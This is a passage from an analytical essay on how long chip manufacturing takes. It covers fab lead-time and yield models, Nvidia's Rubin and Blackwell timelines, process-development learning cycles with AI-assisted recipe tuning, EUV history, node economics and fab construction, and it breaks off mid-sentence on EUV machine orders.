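Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (2023), built a public model of the time it takes to manufacture a given number of chips. Once the foundry has the finished layout, the central equation is

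fabrication time = (wafers queued ahead ÷ production rate) + (wafers needed ÷ production rate) + wafer cycle time

The production rate is the number of wafers the fab starts and finishes per week for this customer's process. The first term is the wait for earlier orders. The second is the time between starting the customer's first wafer and starting its last, and the third is the time the last wafer spends in the fab. Packaging comes afterwards and adds to the total time.

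The number of wafers depends on the yield, which Ning and colleagues calculate as

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

where A is the area of the die, D the number of defects per unit of area, and α a measure of how strongly defects cluster, which they set to 3. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, so its yield is lower. Large dies therefore cost time twice over, because fewer fit on a wafer and fewer of those work.

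Ning and colleagues use a wafer cycle time of 12 weeks for old process nodes, rising to 20 weeks for 5 nm, and a packaging time of 6 weeks for all nodes.

Suppose a company orders a million good processor dies on a 5 nm process, enough for half a million GPUs that use two dies each, as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin do. Each die measures 800 mm², close to the largest a lithography machine can expose at once. About 64 of them fit on a standard wafer, and at a yield of 70% about 45 of those work, so the order needs 1,000,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 22,200 wafers. If the fab makes 10,000 wafers a month for this customer, production takes 2.2 months, or just under 10 weeks. Time in the fab adds 20 weeks and packaging adds 6, for a total of about 36 weeks.

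The first chips leave the packaging plant after 26 weeks. From then on, about 100,000 good dies come out every week. This lead time postpones the first chips but doesn't limit how many come out each week, just as a long pipe delays the first water without reducing the flow.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters:

| Change to the example | Weeks until the last chip |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
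| Twice the production rate | 31 |
| Five times the production rate | 28 |
| Half the production rate | 45 |
| 20,000 wafers from other customers ahead in the queue | 44 |
| Twice the density of defects (yield falls to 51%) | 39 |
| Wafer cycle time four weeks shorter | 32 |

Even unlimited capacity would save less than ten weeks, because the other 26 weeks don't depend on how many wafers the fab can start. Those 26 weeks make up nearly all of the time for small orders. For an order ten times as large at the same production rate, most of the time would depend on fab capacity.

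The 36-week figure is probably too low for a real AI chip. The example assumes no queue. Ning and colleagues also do this by default, because foundries publish little about their order books. The example also leaves out mask making, respins, and the part of their packaging equation that adds testing and assembly time as the number of chips, dies and transistors grows. Joining large dies to stacks of memory probably also takes longer than packaging an ordinary chip. Ning and colleagues say industry secrecy makes it impossible to verify the model's absolute results, and they recommend using it to compare designs.

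The model does account for the fact that advanced packaging can't begin until all the parts are there. Ning and colleagues therefore count only the slowest of a chip's different dies. Late memory can delay assembly in the same way. If the processor dies in the example are ready in week 30 but the last memory stacks arrive in week 34, the order finishes in week 40. Getting the processor dies out of the fab four weeks earlier wouldn't make the order finish any sooner.

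### What money can and can't shorten

Companies can reduce the two terms that depend on the production rate by paying for a larger share of existing capacity. They can reserve it years ahead, pay in advance or outbid other customers. This lengthens those customers' waits unless someone builds new capacity, which takes far longer than filling the whole order.

Better use of the machines helps everyone, but so far only a little. Wang cites a 2026 McKinsey analysis that associates AI in fab operations with 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected applications. If the entire fab became 5% faster, the order in the example would finish about half a week earlier. Speeding up machines that aren't the bottleneck might not change the finish date.

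Hot lots, or priority batches, have a shorter wafer cycle time because they spend less time waiting. Their processing time stays the same, and other wafers wait longer. This is useful for the 25 or so wafers that produce the first samples or test a respin, but it can't work for all 22,200 wafers in the example because they would compete with one another for priority.

Companies can probably save the most time by starting production at risk, which means ordering volume wafers before the first chips have passed their tests. Suppose first silicon arrives 10 weeks after tape-out and testing takes another 12. A company that waits for the test results before placing the example order gets its last chips 10 + 12 + 36 = 58 weeks after tape-out. If it orders when first silicon arrives, it gets them after 46 weeks.

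The danger is that the tests uncover a serious fault. After 12 weeks the fab has started every wafer in the order, and at an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer the company could lose about $440 million. Let p be the probability that it has to throw the wafers away, C their cost, and V the value of having the chips 12 weeks sooner. Starting early pays if

(1 − p) × V > p × C, or equivalently p < V ÷ (V + C)

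Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. If V is $2 billion, starting early pays as long as p is below 82%. The company can limit its loss by starting fewer wafers or by pausing them before the wiring layers are added.

V may be much smaller for a company that already sells a good chip. If Nvidia delivers Rubin three months late, it can sell more Blackwell in the meantime, so it loses only the difference in profit. With V at $200 million, p would have to be below 31%. A newcomer with no older chip to sell has more reason to take the risk, if it can afford the loss.

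How fast a company brings a chip to market is partly a commercial choice. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025), Negele examined the steps from tape-out to mass production for GPUs on existing process nodes. He concludes that design companies could probably speed up these steps further if they were willing to spend more than is now economically viable. Negele considers this speed important because it affects how quickly computing power can help to produce more computing power. If saving a few weeks became much more valuable, for example because AI research was advancing very fast, companies would have reason to pay for measures they now reject.

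More spending could not eliminate the time it takes to process a wafer, though, and each reduction in delay would still be a one-time gain. If price-performance grows 49% a year, as Epoch AI measured, getting every chip to buyers ten weeks sooner would raise the price-performance available to them at a given time by about 8%.

### Faster mask computation

Some of the largest reported speedups in chip manufacturing are in the software that prepares masks. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes cuLitho, Nvidia's software for doing this work on GPUs, and reports speedups of up to 57 times over the CPU programs that foundries use in production. Most of the team works at Nvidia and the rest at IMEC, a Belgian research centre for chip technology.

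The software simulates how light will print each shape, compares the result with the intended one, moves the edges and tries again. Simulating the image often takes half the total time, so even if a GPU did this part instantly, the overall speed would at most double. The other half is mostly geometry, such as finding where the edges of trillions of shapes cross, and GPUs are poorly suited to it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore had to redesign those algorithms too, and they made operations that combine or subtract shapes 34 times faster on average.

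A 57-fold speedup would reduce a four-week computation to about 12 hours, but it is less clear that the computation for a typical chip takes four weeks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding up computational lithography with the power and parallelism of GPUs* gives an example in which GPUs cut a run from several days to less than one. That saves a few days, and the mask shop still has to write and inspect the masks.

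A foundry can also use the gain to save money instead of time. Singh, who works at Nvidia, writes in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that a typical mask set takes 30 million or more CPU hours to compute, and that 350 systems with H100 GPUs can replace 40,000 CPU systems. A foundry that makes exactly this replacement does the same work in the same time with far fewer machines. But Singh also says that TSMC, which was moving cuLitho into production, expected shorter cycle times.

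Faster mask computation shortens the wait before the first wafer and before each respin, but it doesn't speed up wafer production. The foundry computes a mask set once per version of a chip, then uses it for every wafer of that version. Even if the computation took no time, each wafer in the example would still need 20 weeks in the fab, and starting all 22,200 wafers would still take ten weeks.

It may help more by improving the masks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a small part of the saved computing time for corrections that keep the pattern accurate when the focus drifts. On test wafers at IMEC, this widened the range of focus and exposure settings that print correctly by 35% and reduced errors in the position of edges by 19%. If that also raised yield, an order would need fewer wafers. In the example, raising the yield from 70% to 75% would save about half a week and make each chip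 cheaper.

### Nvidia's Rubin from announcement to volume

Nvidia's Rubin shows roughly how long these steps take in total for a company with more money and more influence over its suppliers than almost any other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nvidia announces Rubin |
| August 2025 | Nvidia says the chips have taped out and are in the fab |
| Around the start of November 2025 | The first Rubin GPU has reached Nvidia's laboratories |
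| Late August 2026 | Shipments begin |
| August to October 2026 | Rubin brings in $20 billion |

Nvidia announced Rubin more than a year before the chips were in the fab, so the announcement is a poor starting point for measuring manufacturing time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports an August 2025 statement by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who listed six chips for the platform, including a processor and several networking chips. A complete Rubin system needs all six, so the slowest determines when Nvidia can ship. The chips taped out somewhat before her statement, so Rubin took at least 12 months from tape-out to first shipments, compared with 26 weeks for the first chips in the example.

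Nvidia seems to have started production early. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production* relays a report that Rubin was already on the production line a few days after the first GPU reached the laboratory, and that Nvidia had samples of the new HBM4 memory from all the major makers. This is weak evidence by itself, because "on the production line" could refer to more test chips. But the shipping date also suggests an early start. With 20 weeks in the fab and 6 in packaging, a chip that shipped in late August 2026 must have started as a wafer by late February, or earlier if building the servers is included. That left Nvidia less than four months to test its first silicon before committing wafers for customers.

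Once volume began to rise, it rose quickly. In June 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that suppliers expected to finish the transition between products that quarter and to see volumes rise from the next. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* described the planned increase as the fastest in the company's history, and Nvidia then met the $20 billion target. If each two-die GPU brought in $50,000, including its share of the server, Nvidia sold 400,000 GPUs, or 800,000 dies, which is nearly the size of the example order, in a single quarter. Nvidia could do this only because the wafers had been moving through the fab for months before the first sale.

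Blackwell shows how a late fault can disrupt such a schedule. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. That summer, TechPowerUp relayed press reports that TSMC had found a problem in the die connecting two Blackwell GPUs. According to these reports, Nvidia had to redesign the part and go through another production test, which would push significant shipments into the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia confirmed in August 2024 that it had changed a mask to improve the yield. It recorded $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter from November to January. Volume therefore arrived three to five months after Nvidia disclosed the fix, slightly sooner than the reports had predicted.

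## Developing new manufacturing processes through physical experiments

Rubin, Blackwell and Jalapeño all use process nodes that TSMC had developed before anyone finished the chips' layouts. A new node takes years to develop, and TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* (2025) puts the cost of research and development at close to ten billion dollars. Engineers do most of this work by running wafers through a fab, measuring the results and adjusting the process. AI may reduce the number of attempts they need, but they still have to wait for the fab to process the wafers for each attempt.

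### What a new process has to achieve

According to Semiconductor Engineering, an advanced process can have 600 to 1,000 steps or more. Each step has a recipe of machine settings, such as pressure, temperature and gas flows. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly half the steps use plasma, an electrically charged gas that etches material away or deposits it. For a plasma step, engineers typically test about a hundred combinations of settings out of potentially many trillions.

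A recipe also has to keep working when conditions change slightly. Shang-Yi Chiang, who used to lead TSMC's research and development, describes in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) how an inexperienced transistor designer would choose settings that met every requirement without checking the settings around them. A small deviation could then ruin the transistor. Steps affect one another too. The heat needed for a late layer can change an early one, so two recipes that work separately may fail together.

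When the full sequence starts to produce some working chips, engineers try to find out what ruins the others. This is called yield learning, and it matters more for AI chips than for most others because their dies are so large. The yield formula that Ning and colleagues use gives these figures:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 100 mm² phone chip | Yield of an 800 mm² AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 8% |
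| 0.2 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 69% |

A phone company can start using a node before it is economical for large AI dies. TSMC's 3 nm process reached iPhones in 2023, but Nvidia's Rubin, which uses a process from the same family, began shipping only in August 2026. Yield is only one reason for the gap, because Nvidia also considers wafer prices and supply. Still, buyers of AI chips may wait about three years for a node that is already in production.

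Companies often report yields for small test memories, which are a poor guide to yields for large dies. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's second-quarter 2026 earnings call gives a yield of about 90% for a 256-megabit memory on A14, a future node. At the memory density of TSMC's 5 nm process, such a memory would cover about 8 mm². By the same formula, the defect density that leaves 90% of these memories working would leave only about 1% of 800 mm² dies free of defects. The real gap is probably smaller, because memory is packed more tightly than most logic and designers of large chips include spare circuits. But A14 still needs a lot of yield learning before it can produce large AI chips cheaply.

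### The arithmetic of learning cycles

Chiang describes process development as a series of learning cycles. Engineers simulate an idea and run a group of wafers to test it, giving some of the wafers different settings. When the wafers come out of the fab, the engineers measure and analyse them, decide what to improve and start again. In his time, a generation took roughly six cycles. As a formula,

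development time = number of cycles × (time in the fab + time to measure + time to decide)

If a full run takes three months, six consecutive runs take 18 months, even if measurements and decisions are instant. For advanced processes, a run can take up to 20 weeks. With two more weeks per run for measuring and deciding, six cycles take 132 weeks, or about two and a half years. These delays may explain part of the recent slowdown in new nodes. Development wafers usually get priority, which shortens each cycle, but a modern node may need more than six cycles.

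Wafers spend part of their time in the fab waiting. The average cycle time equals the number of wafer lots in the fab divided by the number started per month. In Semiconductor Engineering's example, a fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month has an average cycle time of three months. A company can shorten development runs by keeping fewer lots in the fab, but then expensive machines will be idle more often.

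Chiang attributed much of TSMC's early success to reducing this waiting. Board members from other chipmakers once asked him how TSMC could develop a process generation in a year or a year and a half when their companies needed two years. He answered that his engineers worked three shifts, so their wafers moved 24 hours a day instead of eight. He admitted that this threefold difference was a bit exaggerated, since night shifts are less effective. AI agents that make decisions at night could give companies without night shifts the same advantage, but TSMC already has most of it.

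Running more wafers in parallel can reduce the number of cycles. Suppose engineers need to narrow down one setting to 1/64 of its possible range, and each test shows whether the setting is too high or too low. With one test per cycle, they halve the range each time and need six cycles. With *k* tests per cycle, they divide the range into *k* + 1 parts, so

number of cycles = ln 64 ÷ ln(*k* + 1)

Running three tests at a time reduces the six cycles to three, running seven reduces them to two, and running 63 finds the answer in one. At three months per cycle, running all 63 at once takes 3 months instead of 18, but requires about ten times as many tests.

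Testing many wafers at once works only if engineers know which setting to vary. If a blocked contact keeps a transistor from switching on, they can't measure how well it switches until they fix the contact. If four faults each hide the next, fixing them takes at least four cycles, however many wafers the company runs. The number of combinations also quickly exceeds what a company can afford to test, since ten settings with three values each give 59,049 combinations.

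AI can save far more time by reducing the number of cycles than by speeding up the analysis between them. For example, six cycles take 90 weeks if each requires 13 weeks in the fab, one week of measuring and one week of deciding. If AI shortens measuring and deciding to half a week together, development takes 81 weeks, or 10% less. If its suggestions also let engineers finish in four cycles, development takes 54 weeks, or 40% less than the original 90.

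### Experiments on part of the process

Engineers can answer some questions with a short-loop experiment, in which they run only the steps they need, such as depositing one film on a wafer and etching holes in it. This can take days instead of months. A short loop is enough when they can measure the result straight away and later steps won't change it much, as with film thickness, hole shape or wire resistance. They need a full run to find out how a finished transistor behaves after all the later heating, or how many complete chips work.

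Fast analysis matters much more in short loops. If processing takes two days, measurement one day and decisions two days, making the decisions instantly shortens the loop from five days to three. In Chip History's *Faster learning cycles*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson describes companies that centralised or outsourced their measurement laboratories to save money. Their wait for an answer rose from a day or less to one or two weeks. A team that waits two weeks falls 13 days behind a team that waits one day in each cycle, so after seven cycles it is about three months behind.

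Hutcheson calls the gains from faster cycles "exponential" in his title, but in this calculation the lag grows only in proportion to the number of cycles. He says most of the slow companies had given up on new nodes by the 65 nm generation, and he dismisses capital costs as an excuse. But fabs were becoming much more expensive at the time, so slow measurements were probably not the only reason these companies gave up.

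### A material that passed every test

TSMC's 0.18-micron process, developed in the late 1990s, shows why a company can't rely on short loops and simulation alone. To insulate the metal wires from each other, Chiang's team replaced a material deposited from vapour with HSQ, a cheaper one that could be spread over the wafer as a liquid and baked. HSQ performed well and passed all the reliability tests in development. But chips began to fail once TSMC started producing them in large volumes, and engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to switch back to the old material.

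Chiang thought that HSQ shrank differently as it dried and put stress on the structure, but said he couldn't explain the failure beyond that. A simulation can predict such a failure only if it includes the mechanism that causes it. Small tests can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one chip in a thousand, a test of 100 chips has a 90% chance of missing it, and engineers would need to test about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it. A new process may not produce that many good chips. Testing more chips in parallel catches rarer faults, but doesn't make slow-developing faults appear any sooner.

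The episode also shows how secrecy slows progress. TSMC later learned that Texas Instruments had had the same failure with HSQ. For the 0.13-micron generation, IBM and its partners chose another spin-on insulator, while Chiang refused to use one again. IBM's material had reliability problems too, and TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers with copper wires and the new kind of insulator. An AI system trained only on published papers would probably have learned of HSQ's advantages but not of these failures.

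### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, ran the best-known comparison of human engineers and algorithms in process development. Both had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They chose values for 11 settings, and a simulator returned six measurements of the resulting hole and a picture of its cross-section. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of one or more recipes cost another $1,000 for using the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets.

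Three senior and three junior engineers played the game. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best engineer finished after spending $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each. These algorithms fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment. They started with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer, and one run that was allowed to continue past the engineer's cost finished at $739,000.

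The algorithms did much better when the engineer began the work and then handed it over to them. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting, which alone made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed, raising the chance to 0.27%. If the handover came very early, the combination still usually cost more than the engineer alone. With the handover at the best point, the best algorithm finished at a median cost of $52,000, half the engineer's cost. Handovers after that point cost more, because the engineer spent money on fine adjustments that the algorithm made more efficiently.

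Halving the cost did not necessarily halve the time, because the algorithms submitted one recipe per batch while the engineers averaged four. At four per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The $52,000 run must have taken between 10 and 26 batches, depending on how much of the money the engineer spent before handing over to the algorithm. If every batch takes a day, the engineer and algorithm together could have been anywhere from twice as fast as the engineer alone to somewhat slower. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once would probably save more time.

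The game also left out much of what makes real development hard. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik says she first wanted to use real wafers, but her boss suggested a simulation so that noise and differences between wafers wouldn't affect the results. The simulator reproduced real etching only qualitatively. The task also covered only a single step, and making one recipe cheaper to find doesn't necessarily reduce the number of full runs.

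### What newer AI systems add

The algorithms of 2023 lost mainly because they had no prior information about etching. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about it, so they could take over part of the engineer's role at the start. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. If each exposure is long enough, the surface fills up and the film grows by a fixed amount per cycle. The agent had to find the shortest exposure times that would achieve this.

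Yanguas-Gil, of Argonne National Laboratory, tested agents using OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and GPT-5 on five simulated processes. The agents reported success in all but one run, usually after 5 to 26 experiments, but they sometimes stopped too early. When the first guess for a slow process was much too short, GPT-5 chose times that produced, on average, only 86% of the full film growth per cycle. Results also varied a lot between runs with the same setup, and earlier choices sometimes misled the agents.

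Tuning two exposure times with a smooth formula is easier than tuning 11 interacting plasma settings. Still, the agents got close to the answer without an engineer's data, which the earlier algorithms needed. Argonne has also built a real deposition machine that such an agent could control.

Planning a whole sequence of steps is harder. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) describes language models as surprisingly fluent at drafting process flows but prone to proposing steps that the available machines can't perform or that would overheat or contaminate earlier layers. The paper recommends a separate checker that applies physical rules and rejects such plans. This can prevent wasted wafers, but it can't rule out a failure like that of HSQ unless someone already knows the relevant rule.

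*VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals, layout analysis tools and ten runs of commercial software to develop a recipe for mask correction. The task includes adding local rules for newly found trouble spots, which ordinary optimisation can't do because nobody defined those rules in advance. The feedback comes from software, so the model can test its ideas without using wafers. The benchmark is based on a free 45 nm design kit, which is much simpler than a current process.

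Faster simulation could move more experiments into software. *EPreNet*, a neural network from 2026, predicts the shape that etching will leave. The paper also describes an earlier network that predicted errors in the width of etched patterns to within 15% on average. That accuracy may be enough to discard bad recipes, but probably not to approve a final one. Engineers can also use each full run to correct the simulator, so later runs start from better guesses.

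None of these papers measures how much sooner a company finished developing a node by using AI. They make it plausible that AI can already eliminate a good share of the experiments on single steps, but it is much less clear whether AI can reduce the number of full runs.

### Scarce machines and unwritten knowledge

More experiments also need more machines and clean-room space. A company can take these from production, which leaves it with fewer chips to sell, or build a separate research centre. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, is investing $5 billion in the EPIC Center, a research centre in Silicon Valley that TSMC joined in 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials and TSMC partner at the EPIC Center*.

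Applied Materials says in *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* that research, equipment development and pilot production have traditionally happened in different places, and that the handoffs have delayed the industry by years at a time. At the centre, chipmakers can test new machines earlier. Electronic Design's *Applied Materials to Build $4 Billion Lab Focused on New Process Tech* (2023) reported that the company aims to speed up the development of new manufacturing technologies by 30%. Applied Materials sells the machines, and the centre is too new to have shown whether it can meet this goal.

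Robots help less in a fab than in many other laboratories, because machines already carry and process the wafers. People still repair equipment, prepare unusual samples and work out why two supposedly identical machines give different results. Much of what they know isn't written down. In the Computer History Museum interview, Chiang recalls that when WaferTech, TSMC's new fab in the US state of Washington, performed badly in 1999, TSMC sent 20 experienced people from Taiwan for two years to fix it.

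The economic study *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* also found that some knowledge is lost when a process moves away from where engineers developed it. It attributes improvements in yield to deliberate problem-solving, not simply to making more wafers. This is encouraging for automation because AI can do some of that work. A chipmaker could also train a model on its records of failed experiments, which no outsider has, but the model couldn't learn what engineers never recorded.

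### Three decades of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to get from the first images to mass production. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese company NTT presented the first images in 1986. ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006. Samsung started volume production with EUV in 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019.

Glass and air absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV lithography machines need a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). The source therefore has to be extremely bright. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. Volume production needed about 250 watts, which ASML demonstrated only in 2017, after years in which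 sources produced a small fraction of that.

A dim light source also slows other research. At 10 watts, a wafer takes 25 times as long to expose as at 250, so engineers can expose far fewer wafers to test masks, light-sensitive chemicals and the machine's reliability. Better simulations of the tin plasma might have helped, but engineers would still have had to build each new source and run it long enough to see what wore out.

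EUV lithography took thirty years to develop, probably much longer than the physics required. Chipmakers found ways to keep using older lithography, which made EUV less urgent, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC did not invest in ASML to speed up EUV development until 2012. With more money and urgency from the beginning, the industry might have finished many years sooner.

EUV still needs work now that it is in production. A 2026 review, *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, covers defects in the light-sensitive coating. The coating's chemistry limits which process settings can work, while the shapes on the wafer limit which chemistry is suitable. The review proposes using AI to adjust both together rather than in sequence. This could reduce the number of experimental cycles, but the review presents only a framework, without results from a fab.

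### TSMC's 3 nm node

Shilov (2021) noted in *TSMC Roadmap Update* that TSMC had introduced a new manufacturing technology roughly every two years for a decade. Its 3 nm node, N3, took longer. SemiAnalysis dates the first shipments of the 5 nm node, N5, to the third quarter of 2020 and those of N3 to the first quarter of 2023, two and a half years later. Most customers waited even longer because they skipped the first version of N3.

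Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, report that TSMC's original 3nm process, later called N3B, used EUV for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as N5. Some layers had lines so close together that TSMC had to print them in two exposures. Yields were poor, and the wiring didn't perform as well as planned. TSMC then developed a second version, N3E, with slightly wider spacing between wires, single exposures and only 19 EUV layers. It also went back to N5's larger memory cell.

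TSMC said that the change from N3B to N3E reduced the complexity, cost and cycle time of the process. The simpler process therefore had fewer sources of defects and shortened each remaining learning cycle. But N3E reached volume production about three years after N5, and designers who had already prepared circuit blocks for N3B had to redo them.

TSMC's management is unlikely to be the only cause of its 3 nm delay. Gwennap reported in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that Samsung's 3 nm process had also slipped, even though it used a different kind of transistor. TSMC's next node, N2, took three years as well. N3B entered production in the fourth quarter of 2022, and N2 was on track for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

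TSMC's N2 process uses nanosheet transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon. According to TSMC, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2022 that the company had been working on these transistors for more than 15 years. As with chip designs, the interval between nodes is therefore much shorter than the time from research to production. AI that speeds up early transistor research could take a decade or more to affect the chips available to buyers, unless it also speeds up the later stages.

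### What a new node adds

The gain in transistors per dollar has become small. *Defying Moore*, an article that argues for specialised chips on older nodes, collects estimates of the cost per transistor:

| Node | Wafer price (12 nm = 1) | Cost per transistor (12 nm = 1) | Gain in transistors per dollar over the node above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 | 61% |
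| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 | 4% |

Multiplying the article's wafer prices by its figures for circuit area gives a 21% fall in cost from 5 nm to 3 nm, not the 4% it reports. Patel and Ahmad's best case for N3E is between the two. They estimate up to 56% more transistors in the same area for a 35% higher wafer price, which gives 1.56 ÷ 1.35 = 1.16 times as many transistors per dollar. Most designs would get only about 30% more transistors, because memory cells hardly shrink, and would therefore get about 4% fewer per dollar.

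The newest nodes may make transistors more expensive. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor was roughly flat for years but rises at N2 and A16, the node after it. The size of the rise depends on wafer prices, which TSMC doesn't publish. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* cites a report of $30,000 per N2 wafer, about 66% more than for 3 nm. PhoneArena repeats a rumour that the increase is only 10% to 20%. If N2 fits 20% more transistors on a wafer, a 66% increase would mean 28% fewer transistors per dollar, while an increase of 10% to 20% would mean between a 9% gain and no change.

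Even the best case for N3E, 16% over three years, is about 5% a year. Computing power per dollar has grown by 30% to 40% a year over the long run, so cheaper transistors now contribute little to that growth.

For AI chips, however, wafers are a minor cost. If a $20,000 wafer yields 45 good dies, the two dies in a large GPU cost about $900, while the GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A 66% higher wafer price would add about $600. Memory, packaging and the designer's profit margin account for far more of the GPU's price, although wafer prices would matter more if competition reduced those margins.

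A new node is more useful to AI companies because it fits more transistors on the largest die a machine can print and uses less energy per operation. VectorShift lists A14's advantages as 10% to 15% more speed or 25% to 30% less power, along with about 20% higher density. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a large AI die from 7 nm to 3 nm, with no other improvement, makes language models run at most 1.45 times as fast. The calculation adds up the time left in each part of the work, as Wang's does for chip projects. More transistors speed up the arithmetic, but moving data to and from memory takes just as long because memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the process node. Real chips gain more because designers add faster memory with each generation. But TSMC took about five years to develop those two new nodes, and AI chips have usually gained more than a factor of 1.45 in two years from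 all sources together.

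## Building chip factories and data centres

A company that needs more chips than existing fabs can make has to wait several years. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach its planned output (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). A fab started in December 2026 would therefore begin production around 2029 and reach its planned output around 2030 or 2031.

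At the yield in the earlier example, one fab producing 20,000 wafers a month could supply enough dies for about 5.4 million two-die GPUs a year. That is more than a quarter of all the AI chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

### How long a fab takes

A fab needs a large, vibration-free site with reliable water and power. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) cites estimates that a fab uses five million gallons of water a day, and says a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Federal, state and local agencies in the United States must also review the plans before construction begins (CSIS, *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*).

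Builders then put up the shell and its mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. According to 3DTested, the chipmaker adds equipment such as lifts and ventilation, and checks that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. It moves in the production machines only after these checks. Most take hours or days to install and tune, but the most advanced lithography machines take much longer. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers.

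VerWey calculated how long 635 new fabs took to go from the start of construction to the start of production. In 2025, TechSpot reported more recent figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs.

| Place | Period | What the figure covers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1990–2020 | Start of construction to start of production | 22 |
| Japan | 1990–2020 | Same | 19 |
| Taiwan | 2010–2020 | Same | 21 |
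| China | 2010–2020 | Same | 22 |
| United States | 2010–2020 | Same | 30 |
| Taiwan, one very large fab | Reported 2025 | Construction | 20 |
| Europe | Reported 2025 | Permits and design to first wafers | 34 |
| United States | Reported 2025 | Permits and design to first wafers | 38 |

The first five rows leave out permits and planning, which probably explains much of the gap between the two American figures. Ning and colleagues give three to four years before a new foundry can start production, which fits experience in America and Europe better than in Taiwan. VerWey's averages also include many older fabs that were simpler to equip than a fab for 3 nm chips.

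Physics alone can't explain how long fabs take to build. The average time in the United States rose from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s, while China's fell from about 25 months in the 2000s to 22. TechSpot attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience, and reports that construction costs about twice as much in the United States, though the machines cost about the same. VerWey puts the building at 20% to 40% of a fab's total cost. If the building makes up 30% of the cost in Taiwan, doubling the price of construction makes an American fab 30% more expensive overall.

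TSMC's site in Arizona shows that customers can persuade a chipmaker to bring production forward. The first fab there has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC finished the building for the second fab in 2025 and planned to start installing machines in the third quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that American customers had persuaded TSMC to move production from 2028 to the second half of 2027. In October, TSMC narrowed this to the third quarter, according to Zhang (2026), in the Chinese-language *TSMC Earnings Call*. So even with a finished building and customers pressing for earlier production, equipping the fab and starting production takes about a year.

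TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm, the family of processes that Rubin uses. The *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists new 3 nm fabs in Tainan for the first half of 2027, in Arizona for the second half and in Japan for 2028. TSMC has since added another in Tainan for early 2028. All will open more than four years after 3 nm production began. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm, which is quicker but leaves less capacity for chips such as Blackwell.

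### Ordering lithography machines

ASML delivers an EUV machine more than a year after a chipmaker orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Building and testing one in ASML's clean rooms used to take about 22 weeks, and ASML is trying to reduce this to 15 or 16. It is running fewer tests and using former research space for production.

Saving six or seven weeks barely shortens a wait of more than a year, but it frees space for other machines. If the clean rooms hold a fixed number of machines at a time,

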